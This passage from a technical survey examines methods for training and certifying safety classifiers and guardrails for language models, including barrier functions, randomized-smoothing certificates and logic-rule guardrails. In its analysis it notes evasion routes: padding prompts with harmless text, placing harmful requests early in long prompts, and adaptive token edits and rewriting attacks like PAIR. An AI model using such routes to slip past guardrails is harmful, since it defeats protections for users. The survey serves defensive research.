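If there are only finitely many possible inputs and the developer keeps every counterexample as a hard constraint, the loop must end, because no input can be a counterexample twice. It ends either with a proof or with the discovery that no weights satisfy all the constraints. Neural network training usually doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, because it only adds the counterexample to the loss. Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, point out that retraining may leave the old counterexample in place or create new ones. They propose allowing a fixed number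 of unsafe steps before training returns to the last safe weights, but they report no results.

### A spam classifier with five verified properties

The booster-fixer method, published in 2021, applies the loop to security classifiers, including one that detects spam accounts on Twitter. The method enforces global robustness properties, which must hold for every input, not just those near known examples. Each classifier is an ensemble of logic rules. During training, a "booster" increases its capacity and a "fixer" uses counterexamples from a purpose-built verifier to enforce the properties.

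A made-up example shows why rules suit this loop. Suppose the property is that posting more links never lowers an account's spam score. One rule adds 2 to the score if the account posts more than 50 links a day. Another subtracts 1 if it posts more than 200 a day and is over a year old, perhaps because many such accounts in the training data belong to news outlets. The verifier finds a pair of two-year-old accounts that break the property. The one that posts 150 links a day scores 2, and the one that posts 250 scores 1.

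To correct this pair, training has to raise the second rule's weight from −1 to at least 0. This also corrects every other pair of old accounts, because the same rule applies to them, but it makes the classifier more likely to flag news outlets. The two rules divide all accounts into a few groups with constant scores, so a solver can check every case. A large ensemble has too many groups to list, but a developer can write the search as an integer linear program and give it to an exact solver.

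The method produced classifiers with verified properties on three security datasets. The Twitter account classifier satisfied five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. If the second figure is in percentage points, the classifier would raise 1,000 more false alarms per million harmless accounts. That increase would be about twice the share of all queries that Anthropic's newer guardrail flagged.

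Spam detection is also easier to specify than harmful-prompt detection, because a property about the number of links has a clear meaning for every account. The coordinates of a prompt's activation vector have no comparable meaning, which makes a property that should hold for every such vector much harder to write.

### Branch and bound inside training

A control barrier function is a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states of a machine. It gives each state *x* a score *h*(*x*), and the states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The function must meet two conditions:

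- *h* is negative at every forbidden state.
- At every permitted state, the controller has an allowed action that keeps the rate of change of *h* at or above −γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant.

At the boundary, *h* is 0, so the second condition means that some action stops *h* from falling. A machine that starts in the safe set can therefore stay there. A barrier function resembles a safety classifier, but it also has to account for what can happen next.

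*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks as barrier functions with a verifier inside the training loop. Every 20 epochs, the verifier divides the state space into boxes. It uses CROWN to bound *h* in each box and related methods to bound its slopes, then combines these with limits on the machine's motion. If the bounds do not prove both conditions, it splits the box and tries again, because smaller boxes usually give tighter bounds. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier stops splitting when a box's radius reaches 0.005 and adds the centre of every unresolved box to the training data.

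Some of these centres may not be real counterexamples, because the bounds may be too loose, but training on them cannot cause a false proof. Errors in the limits on the machine's motion could cause one. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating these limits with Taylor models or estimating them by sampling, but sampling could miss the extremes and make the verifier unsound.

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a network with 36 hidden neurons. The table compares it with training guided by an SMT solver and with NeuralCLBF, an earlier method without a verifier. The third column comes from a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 states.

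| Method | Total time | States violating the second condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 1,214 seconds | 0 per million | Proved |
| SMT solver | 5,312 seconds | 7,742 per million | Not proved after 100 rounds |
| NeuralCLBF | 585 seconds | 13 per million | No proof attempted |

Each check took about 15 seconds with either verifier. But branch and bound took 0.004 seconds per counterexample, compared with 1.34 for the SMT solver, so it produced roughly 4,000 counterexamples per check instead of about 11. The much larger supply of training points probably explains most of the difference.

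With 13 failures per million states, a test of 10,000 random states would find no failure in the NeuralCLBF network about 88% of the time.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot learned to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. A filter replaced each action the robot chose with the closest one allowed by the barrier function. The robot had no unsafe runs during training with the filter, while several runs without it ended in collisions. However, the robot's final reward was lower with the filter. Wang and colleagues note that the theory assumes a controller that acts continuously, which no digital controller does.

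The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving every axis once produces four boxes for the two-dimensional pendulum, but would produce about 10²³¹ for a 768-dimensional activation vector. Complete verifiers for classifiers therefore often split uncertain ReLUs instead, although the number of cases can also grow exponentially.

### Sampling verdicts and program paths

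Random sampling can produce a gradient from a pass-or-fail verdict alone. In the earlier one-weight classifier, the specification holds exactly when *w* > 1, so the verdict has zero slope at *w* = 0.9. If a developer makes many copies of this classifier, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each copy's weight, and verifies them all, about 16% will pass. This share rises smoothly with *w*, and its slope at *w* = 0.9 is about 2.4, so training can increase it. But each sample requires a full run of the verifier. And at *w* = −3 practically no copy would pass, so the samples wouldn't show which way to change *w*.

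In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) present DSE, a method that samples paths through a program to train neural networks embedded in ordinary code with "if" statements. A guardrail contains such a statement if the output of a low-compute probe determines whether a request goes to a second classifier.

In their example, a program takes an input *x* between −5 and 5, and a network computes *y* from it. If *y* is at most 1, the program sets *z* to *x* + 10, and otherwise to *x* − 5. The specification requires *z* to be at most 1. The first path gives values from 5 to 15 and always fails, while the second gives values from −10 to 0 and always passes. The network's weights affect only which path the program takes. If a verifier merges the two paths into one interval, from −10 to 15, small changes in the weights don't move its limits,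 so the gradient is zero.

DSE keeps the paths separate and gives each a probability. If the network's output ranges from −2 to 2, three quarters of that range leads to the unsafe path, so DSE samples that path with probability 0.75. If the loss is how far the upper limit of *z* exceeds 1, the unsafe path has a loss of 14 and the safe path 0, for an average of 10.5. Raising both limits of the network's output by 0.1 lowers the unsafe path's probability to 0.725 and the average loss to 10.15. The average therefore has a useful gradient, even though the loss on each path is constant.

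In general, both the losses and the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient has two parts:

average of (gradient of the path's loss) + average of (path's loss × gradient of log *p*),

where *p* is the path's probability. The first part makes individual paths safer, and the second makes unsafe paths less likely. In the example, only the second part matters. For a shift of the whole output range, each sampled unsafe path contributes 14 × (−1/3), or about −4.7, and each safe path contributes 0. Their average is the true slope of −3.5, but any one sample is well off.

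The noise gets worse as the program becomes safer. Yang and Chaudhuri sample 50 paths for each part of the input range. If the unsafe path's probability has fallen to 0.001, then about 95% of the time all 50 samples will miss it and the measured loss will be zero. A low sampled loss therefore does not prove that the program is safe, as Yang and Chaudhuri acknowledge. They check the trained program separately with a sound analysis that covers all paths.

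A more precise analysis can also remove the training signal. If DSE splits the input range into very small pieces, each piece may follow only one path. That path's probability is then fixed at 1, so nothing pushes the program towards a safer path. The tightest bounds in certified training had a similar drawback.

The original DiffAI cannot handle general "if" statements, so Yang and Chaudhuri compared DSE with their own extension of it. They tested five small program patterns, each with three network sizes. The extension had no paths proved safe in 11 of the 15 cases, while DSE had at least 70% proved safe in every case. Yang and Chaudhuri designed these programs to show how the methods differ. Both methods reached 100% on the pattern that didn't require switching between branches.

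The larger tests, which involved a thermostat, aircraft avoiding a collision, two vehicles on a racetrack, and a cart balancing a pole, are better evidence. With 200 training examples, DSE produced programs with about 80% of their paths proved safe. The DiffAI extension failed to produce safe programs in three of the four tests and needed thousands of examples to reach 80% on the thermostat. DSE sometimes fitted the training task less well. None of these 80% results guarantees that the whole program is safe, because about a fifth of the paths remain unproved.

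### Correct networks and provable networks

Training on a counterexample directly corrects the classifier at one point, and the effect elsewhere depends on how the network shares its weights. In the spam example, one pair of accounts corrected a whole group, but in a deep network the correction might not reach far beyond the point. A bound covers the entire region, so its gradient can raise the guaranteed minimum even where there are no training points.

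Training on bounds and training on counterexamples also produce different classifiers. The earlier two-unit classifier met its specification from the start, but IBP could prove this only after a training step on the bound. A counterexample-guided loop with an exact verifier would stop immediately. If the loop relied on IBP alone, it could not prove the specification and would have no counterexample to train on.

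Wang and colleagues' method falls between the two. It trains on the centres of unresolved boxes, even if no failure exists there. However, raising the score at the centre does not necessarily tighten the bound for the rest of the box. Wang and colleagues suggest training on the worst state near each sample to make the network easier to verify.

For a linear head, the two signals coincide if the verifier returns the worst corner of the box.

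### Compliance by construction

A developer can avoid the loop by correcting each output as the network runs. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) add a final layer that enforces rules about the order of the scores. One rule for an aircraft collision-avoidance system is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

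The layer checks which rules apply to the input and whether the scores already satisfy them. If they don't, it looks for an order that satisfies all the rules and rearranges the scores into that order. For example, if the first score must not be the lowest, the layer can rearrange (100, 900, 300, 140, 500) into (300, 900, 140, 100, 500). It keeps the network's top choice, here the second class, whenever the rules allow. If the rules contradict each other, it gives no answer.

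Leino and colleagues tested the layer on 45 small networks for the collision-avoidance system, 36 of which were unsafe. The layer made all 36 safe and added 0.26 milliseconds of computation. The reported accuracy was 100%, but the test labels came from the original networks, so this figure measures how often the layer preserved their top choices on the test points. It doesn't measure whether those choices were good advice. ART, a method that trains networks to be safe, also made all 36 safe but matched the original choices only 94.4% of the time.

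Training through the correction layer had no clear advantage over adding the layer after training. This may be because the layer moves scores between classes. In the example, the first class's corrected score, 300, was originally the third class's score. A gradient meant to raise the first class's corrected score would therefore raise the network's original score for the third class.

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) changes the weights instead of the outputs. It places lower and upper limits on the activations that enter the network's last, linear layer, and clips any value outside them. Simple models compute these limits, so the verifier can check the last layer over the whole box of allowed activations without analysing the rest of the network. The check is conservative because the box may contain activations that no input produces.

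Clipping keeps the head's input activations inside the box for every prompt, so a proof about the head applies to the whole network. This closes a gap in the proofs that Kezins and colleagues attempted for safety-classifier heads.

After each gradient step, the method searches the box for a strong counterexample, one that needs a large shift in the outputs to correct. It then projects the last layer's weights, making the smallest change that corrects the stored counterexamples. At the end of training, it repeats the search and projection until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

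The earlier linear head, with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.1, scored 0.57 at its worst corner, (0.5, 0.8), below the threshold of 0.6. A projection makes the smallest change to the weights and bias that raises this corner's score to 0.6, giving weights of about (2.03, −0.96) and a bias of about 0.16. The weights keep their signs, so this corner still has the lowest score in the box, and correcting this one counterexample raises every point in the box to at least 0.6.

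The guarantee holds only if the repeated projections converge. They converged for every model in the study, but Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that they always do. The method had to store only one counterexample at a time for linear properties, and ten for rules that forbid predicting certain pairs of labels together. The proofs do not yet fully account for floating-point errors.

The experiments compared this method with two simpler ones. Correcting only the training labels left violations on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each prediction at run time guaranteed compliance but could make the network about 8,000 times slower on the hardest label rules. The projected networks took about twice as long as ordinary ones. Their accuracy was usually close to the alternatives' and sometimes higher on the label tasks.

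A guardrail could use the same kind of label rule to ensure that it never predicts both "malicious" and "allow" for any request. But to guarantee that it flags every harmful request, the developer would need a formula that identifies harmful requests from the input. Such a formula exists for an approaching aircraft, whose distance and angle the system measures, but a guardrail's classifier has to learn from examples which requests are harmful.

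## Harmful-prompt detectors trained for certification

Very few detectors of harmful text have been built to be certified. Thapliyal trained a toxic-comment classifier with a penalty that keeps its interval bounds narrow, so that a verifier could prove some of its decisions. Most of the other methods run the detector on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and infer statistically from its outputs how it would classify an edited version, which requires no bounds on the network.

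### A penalty on the recurrence

Thapliyal's classifier reads a comment one word at a time and keeps a state vector *x*. For the *t*-th word, with embedding *u*ₜ, it computes

*x*ₜ = *Ax*ₜ₋₁ + *Bu*ₜ,

and after the last word, number *T*, it computes the score *s* = *Cx*_T + *Du*_T. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are learned, and a positive score means "toxic". This is a linear state-space model. Mamba, a language model that reads text with a recurrence instead of attention, uses a more complicated relative of it.

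The region contains every sequence in which each coordinate of each word's embedding has moved by at most δ. IBP gives each state an interval, and the half-widths *r*ₜ of these intervals follow the rule

*r*ₜ = |*A*|*r*ₜ₋₁ + δ|*B*|**1**,

where |*B*|**1** lists the row sums of |*B*|. Let ‖*A*‖ be the largest row sum of |*A*|, and ‖*B*‖ the same for *B*. Each step multiplies the largest half-width by at most ‖*A*‖ and adds at most δ‖*B*‖, so after *t* steps it is at most

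δ‖*B*‖(1 + ‖*A*‖ + ‖*A*‖² + … + ‖*A*‖ᵗ⁻¹).

If ‖*A*‖ is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − ‖*A*‖), however long the text. If ‖*A*‖ is above 1, the sum grows exponentially with the length of the text. After 64 words, the sum is about 62 for a norm of 0.999 and about 2,900 for a norm of 1.091.

Thapliyal therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

λ × max(‖*A*‖ − 1, 0).

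While the norm is above 1, the gradient shrinks every entry in the row with the largest sum. Below 1, the penalty and its gradient are zero. The penalty takes almost no computation, and the verifier never runs during training. Its gradient comes from a formula for how fast the verifier's bounds can grow, whereas certified training differentiates the bounds themselves.

The penalty stops having an effect once the norm falls below 1, so the trained network ended with a norm of about 0.999, where the limit of the sum is 1,000. A penalty that aimed for 0.9 would lower the limit to 10. But a norm of 0.9 would also shrink a word's effect on the state by a factor of at least 800 over the next 64 words, so someone could hide a harmful request from the classifier by putting it at the start of a long prompt.

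### Results on toxic comments

The certified classifier is a toy model with eight states and 32-dimensional embeddings, and its input is limited to 64 words. Thapliyal trained it on 10,000 online comments, with λ = 0.1 and with λ = 0, and tried to certify 600 others. The table shows how many of the correctly classified comments were certified.

| Radius δ | With penalty: all | With penalty: toxic only | Without: all | Without: toxic only |
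|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 41.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 44.1% | 31.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 23.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty clearly helps, and helps more at larger radii. Thapliyal reports that it did not reduce accuracy. But these figures are not certified accuracy, because they leave out the comments the classifier got wrong. The toxic percentages in the second column all match whole numbers out of 34, which suggests that the classifier recognised only 34 toxic comments. The 11.8% at radius 0.001 would then be four of them. Combining the toxic and harmless rates in the same way suggests that it classified only about 55% of the 600 comments correctly.

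The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports the certified share at the smallest radius as 59%, 63% and 68% in different places. The unpenalised network's share falls to zero by 32 words in one passage but is 42% at 64 words in another.

The radii are small compared with the distances Thapliyal measured between the embeddings of related words. A shift of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and 0.001 only reaches the low end of the distances between synonyms. Thapliyal acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because a real edit moves one or two words a long way, while the box allows a small shift in every word.

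The limiting factor for certification is now the margin. The average score of a correctly classified toxic comment was 0.14, and at radius 0.001 the half-width of the output interval was between 0.11 and 0.18 for most examples. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than a stronger penalty on *A*. A verified loss would increase the margins and narrow the intervals, and it would take little compute for a network this small.

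### The larger head has no certificate

The paper's second system is a different network with two recurrent layers and 54,049 parameters. Its inputs are token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model without safety training. In Thapliyal's tests on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, it detected every harmful prompt in all six families of fixed attack templates. Without further training, it also detected 517 of 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, another benchmark.

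The proof does not cover this head because its layer normalisation step makes it nonlinear. Thapliyal states this limit, but the abstract still presents formal certification as the head's main contribution. The same penalty was applied to the larger head, but this does not certify it.

The detection results also need caution. The training set included 100 JailbreakBench goals, and the benchmark has 100 behaviours, so the head had probably seen many of the requests it was tested on. At the default threshold it flagged 55.7% of the difficult harmless prompts, such as legitimate questions about security or chemistry. A higher threshold reportedly cut false alarms to 1.0% and kept detection at 99.0%, but those figures overstate performance if Thapliyal chose the threshold using the test prompts. Attackers defeated the head on direct requests by adapting their word changes to the detector's responses.

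### Why the intervals are not exact

Thapliyal describes the interval calculation as exact, because every operation is linear. That is true of one step that starts from a box, but errors build up over several steps. The following example, which is not from the paper, has two states and one input:

*A* = [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], *B* = (1, 0), *C* = (1, 0), *D* = 0.

Each word's effect on the score is easy to write down. A shift in the last word changes the score by *CB* times the shift, a shift in the word before it by *CAB* times, and so on back to the first word. The shifts are independent, so the worst case adds the sizes of all the effects:

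true half-width = δ(|*CB*| + |*CAB*| + |*CA*²*B*| + …).

The terms here are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0 and so on, and their sum tends to 2.33, so the true half-width never exceeds 2.33δ.

For the first state, the interval rule gives a half-width of δ after one word and adds 0.5δ for every further word. After 64 words the half-width is 32.5δ, about 14 times too wide. This happens because *A* rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step while shrinking it. IBP draws a new upright box around the rotated one each time, and the extra corners cancel the shrinkage.

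A norm below 1 is sufficient for a bounded output but not necessary. In this example, the norm of *A* is exactly 1, so the contraction condition fails, yet the output stays bounded. Even bounded intervals don't require a norm below 1. With *A* = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] and *B* = (1, 1), the norm is 1.5, but the interval for the first state settles at a half-width of 6δ.

Part of the penalty's benefit in the results table may therefore come from tighter intervals rather than a more stable classifier. The exact formula would separate the two effects. With several inputs, each term becomes the sum of the absolute entries of *CA*ᵏ*B*, and if *D* is not zero, it joins the first term. For the toy network, this takes 64 multiplications of an eight-entry vector by a small matrix, and the result is the same for every comment of a given length. The formula would certify at least as many comments as the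 intervals did, perhaps including many for the network trained without the penalty. It also has a gradient with respect to all the weights, so a developer could train on it directly.

### Certifying a linear probe

Thapliyal compared the larger head with a linear probe, which averages a prompt's token embeddings and takes a weighted sum. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on all three benchmarks, meaning that it scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one, while the head reached 0.993, 0.981 and 0.947. Thapliyal argues that the head is still worth having because nobody can certify the probe at any radius.

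That claim is wrong, and the proof takes two lines. If every coordinate of every token embedding moves by at most δ, then so does every coordinate of the average. The lowest score in the region is therefore

*s* − δ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where *s* is the original score and the *w*ᵢ are the probe's weights. This is the closed form that Kezins and colleagues use for a linear head, with the same half-width δ along every axis. It is exact, and the amount subtracted does not grow with the length of the prompt. If the 768 weights had an average size of 0.05, a radius of 0.001 would lower the score by at most 0.038. A penalty on the sum of the |*w*ᵢ|, which is standard in statistics, would do for the probe what the contraction penalty does for the recurrence.

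This probe can also be certified against edits to the tokens themselves. The weighted sum gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed value, and the score is the average value of the prompt's tokens plus a constant. Suppose a ten-token prompt has a total value of 20 and the constant is −1, so the score is 20/10 − 1 = 1. Its two most harmful tokens have a value of 4 each, and the most harmless token in the vocabulary has a value of −3.

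- Replacing one token can lower the total to 13 and the score to 0.3, so the detector still flags the prompt.
- Replacing two can lower the total to 6 and the score to −0.4, so the detector can miss it.
- Adding two tokens leaves a score of at least 0.17, but adding three can lower it to −0.15.

These limits hold for every possible choice of tokens, and when a proof fails, the counterexample is a sequence of tokens instead of an arbitrary point in a box. They also show that the probe is vulnerable to padding, since enough harmless text will dilute any request. The probe also ignores word order. Its perfect scores probably mean that harmful and harmless prompts in these benchmarks use different vocabulary, which isn't guaranteed for the prompts a guardrail receives.

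Probes that read a language model's internal activations are stronger detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their probes resisted jailbreaks almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The box formula also applies to the linear part of such a probe, but the box is around activations. The token calculation doesn't work there because each activation depends on the whole preceding text.

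### Proofs from random masking

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors made by instructing a language model to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe". The simplest version masks each token of the prompt with probability β, runs the detector on the masked prompt, and repeats this many times. The smoothed score is the probability *p* that the detector flags a masked copy. The guardrail blocks the prompt if *p* is at least a threshold τ.

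Suppose an attacker replaces *d* tokens. With probability β*ᵈ*, the mask hides all *d* of them. The masked copy of the edited prompt is then identical to the masked copy of the original, and the detector has to treat them alike. In the remaining cases, some of the edited tokens are visible, and the proof assumes the worst, namely that the detector misses every such copy. Those cases account for at most 1 − β*ᵈ* of the original *p*, so

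smoothed score after the edit ≥ *p* − (1 − β*ᵈ*).

With β = 0.1 and *d* = 2, the mask hides both edits 1% of the time. If the detector flags 99.5% of the masked copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least 0.5% of the masked copies of any version with two tokens replaced. This bound holds for every possible replacement, whether the detector is a small classifier or GPT-4o.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so Chen and colleagues run the detector on a million noisy copies of each prompt and calculate a lower bound for *p* that holds with 99% confidence. The certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 1% chance of error for each prompt. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the average certified radius with GPT-4o as the detector was 2.00 replaced tokens when the noise masked tokens and 2.02 when it swapped them for random ones. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 for masking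 and 1.54 for random swaps.

Short requests leave little room for a certified radius above two tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an editor would have to change before each request stopped being harmful. The largest number of changes at which a request was still harmful averaged 2.12. The method falls short of this limit on longer text. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only about 6.8.

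They also certified against token replacements in a padded region after the first ten tokens of a prompt, to model suffix attacks. The average radius in this region for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 with random swaps. This radius counts replaced tokens inside the padding and does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary added text of that length. None of the certificates covers long, natural-sounding jailbreaks, or insertions and deletions, which shift token positions.

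### The price of a low threshold

In the example above, the guaranteed smoothed score after two edits was 0.5%, which is useful only if the guardrail blocks prompts with scores that low. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, so the guardrail blocks a prompt if the detector flags as few as one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. When they recalculated the radii for a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero.

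Such a low threshold leaves almost no room for mistakes on harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose it after the detector flagged none of 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt they tested, but they acknowledge that this does not establish the false-alarm rate on other prompts. The low threshold also means that the guardrail needs a lot of computation. If an edited request scores exactly at the threshold, the guardrail must check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of finding at least one that the detector flags. The full set of certification experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors.

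More noise does not solve the problem, because a higher β makes the mask more likely to hide both the edits and the words that make the request recognisable. For Llama-3-8B under masking, the average radius fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at 0.25 and 0.94 at 0.5.

*CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce the computation smoothing needs by taking synonyms from a dictionary and from embedding similarity instead of generating replacements with a language model. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an adversarial suffix always stops working once *k* of its characters have changed. The newer guarantee allows the suffix to keep working with probability up to ε, which is more believable. But both guarantees depend on an assumption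 about how the attack behaves, and a suffix designed to survive character changes could violate it. The masking proof assumes nothing about the attack except the number of tokens it replaces.

### Training without a verifier's gradient

The masking proof uses one number from the detector, the share *p* of masked copies it flags. To improve the certificate, a developer only has to raise *p* for harmful prompts, which is ordinary classification on masked text. Training therefore doesn't require propagating bounds through the network or differentiating a verifier's verdict. If training goes badly, the proof remains valid, but *p* is low and the certified radius is small.

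Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model this way in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B on prompts with a random share of the user's tokens hidden, and minimise

−log *P*(correct label | masked prompt).

The masks stop the model from attending to the hidden tokens but keep every other token in its original position. They never hide the system prompt or the chat template. After tuning, the model answers many masked copies of a prompt, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. With 70% of the user's tokens kept, the success rate of one strong automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Certification used 100,000 copies per prompt, and the full set of runs took about 450 GPU-hours.

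Those attack results are encouraging, but the certificates are not valid. Let ρ be the probability that a mask hides all the edited tokens. The paper's theorem states that the edits cannot change the decision if the winning answer leads the other by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ.

A counterexample shows that the error is in the theorem. Suppose a model refuses every masked copy of a harmful prompt, so refusal leads by 100 percentage points, but would comply if it saw one particular token. If an attacker puts that token into the prompt and 70% of tokens are kept, the token is visible in 70% of the copies, and the majority switches to compliance. The theorem would have certified the prompt against this edit, because ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is only 40 points.

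Under the condition in the proof, a lead can be large enough only if ρ is above one half, so the mask has to hide the edits in most copies. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii this condition allows for a model that gets every masked copy of the original prompt right. The last column is calculated from the proof and does not appear in the paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

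| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

At the 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend, the method cannot certify a single edit. The average radius of 14.6 that they report does not follow even from the incorrect theorem. If all 100,000 copies give the right answer, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.99993, so the theorem's condition fails at eight edits. The paper also lets the attacker insert and delete, but the proof compares the two prompts position by position, so it applies only to replacements.

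The training method may still be useful. Chen and colleagues did not train their detectors on damaged text, and tuning on it could raise *p* at high noise levels, where their certificates were weakest. A tuned detector would need to use their low threshold instead of the majority vote. If 70% of tokens are kept and the detector flags every masked copy of the original, a threshold of 0.000046 would allow up to eight replacements.

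The difficulty would then be false alarms, since a mask can also remove the words that make a request harmless. "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a" when the mask hides only the last two words. If the mask hides each word independently with 30% probability, this happens in roughly one copy in 66. A detector that flagged that fragment would block the question, so it has to learn not to flag ambiguous fragments while still recognising harmful requests from the few words that remain.

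## Guardrails that combine learned scores with rules

A guardrail can combine learned models with a logic program. The models estimate facts about a request or an answer, such as whether it concerns weapons, and the program calculates a verdict from those estimates and a list of written rules. The guardrail applies the rules every time it runs, whereas a loss built from fuzzy implications uses them only during training. Developers can read the rules and change one without retraining a model.

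### One rule in a Markov logic network

Kang and Li (2024), in *R2-Guard*, introduced an early guardrail of this kind for language models. Existing classifiers score each category of harm and also give an overall probability that the text is unsafe. Rules such as "if self-harm, then unsafe" connect the scores, and each rule has a weight. A Markov logic network lists every combination of true and false facts and gives each combination the value

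(its probability according to the scores) × exp(total weight of the rules it obeys).

Suppose the self-harm score is 0.8, the overall unsafe score is 0.4, and the only rule, "if self-harm, then unsafe", has a weight of 2.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the scores | Rule obeyed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
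| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two "unsafe" rows make up 2.96 of the 4.32 total, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.68. With a self-harm score of 0.1, the rule would raise it only to 0.42.

Because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, Kang and Li also built a version that groups related categories and handles one group at a time. It cut reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per prompt, with the same average performance.

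Training adjusts the rule weights to reduce the cross-entropy of the final probability. The classifiers stay fixed, so gradients update only the weights, although the formula is also differentiable in the scores. Kang and Li trained the weights on either real examples or simulated scores. To simulate scores, they drew each category's score at random, discarded draws that contradicted a rule between categories, and labelled a draw "unsafe" if any score exceeded 0.5. The simulated data worked about as well as real data on the two datasets they compared. The weights only determine how the scores are combined, and the classifiers contain all the knowledge of language.

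### What the rules added

Kang and Li measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one. Across six datasets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 and LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier, averaged 0.772. A better comparison is an ensemble that takes the highest score from R²-Guard's classifiers without using rules. It averaged 0.816, so the rules added about 0.05.

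The paper's abstract reports a 30.2% improvement over LlamaGuard on the ToxicChat dataset, which is a relative gain from 0.698 to 0.909. The ensemble already reached 0.882, so most of the gain came from combining several classifiers.

R²-Guard also detected an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts under six automated jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble. It did much worse against PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite the request, detecting about 58% and 37% of prompts, compared with 56% and 28% for the ensemble. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a request less harmful, for instance by changing a gun to a water gun, so some of the misses may be justified.

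These detection rates were measured only on harmful prompts, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they do not show how many false alarms each system would raise. False alarms matter here because a rule of the form "if this category, then unsafe" can raise the final score but never lower it. If the category's score is *p* and the rule's weight is *w*, the rule multiplies the odds that the text is harmless by 1 − *p*(1 − exp(−*w*)), which is never above 1 for a positive weight. Ten such rules with *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 2 would raise an overall score from 0.4 to 0.62, above the threshold, even though each category is unlikely.

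### PL-Guard

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog, a language for logic programs whose facts have probabilities. The language model Phi-3 scores one fact at a time. It takes the request, a draft answer and a description of the fact, and the system compares the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the fact gets a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The method trains no part of the system, so no gradients reach the scorer or the rules.

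One of its test prompts was "How do I blow up a balloon?" Phi-3 gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft answer refused the request and 0.621 that the request mentioned a sensitive topic in a harmless context. The rule classifies a refusal in a harmless context as an over-refusal. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.54. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system prompted the model to answer, and it did.

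Multiplying the probabilities makes this threshold harder to reach. If a request is harmful with probability 0.7 and the answer gives harmful instructions with probability 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the system lets the answer through. If the two always occurred together, the probability of both would be 0.7.

A policy usually contains several rules, and PL-Guard acts on the strongest one, giving priority to those about unsafe answers. If it combined them all, weak evidence would add up. Eight independent rules with a probability of 0.1 each would give a combined probability of 0.57.

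Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that often sound dangerous. Another language model, Qwen3.5, graded the answers.

| Method | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully | Safe prompts refused | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
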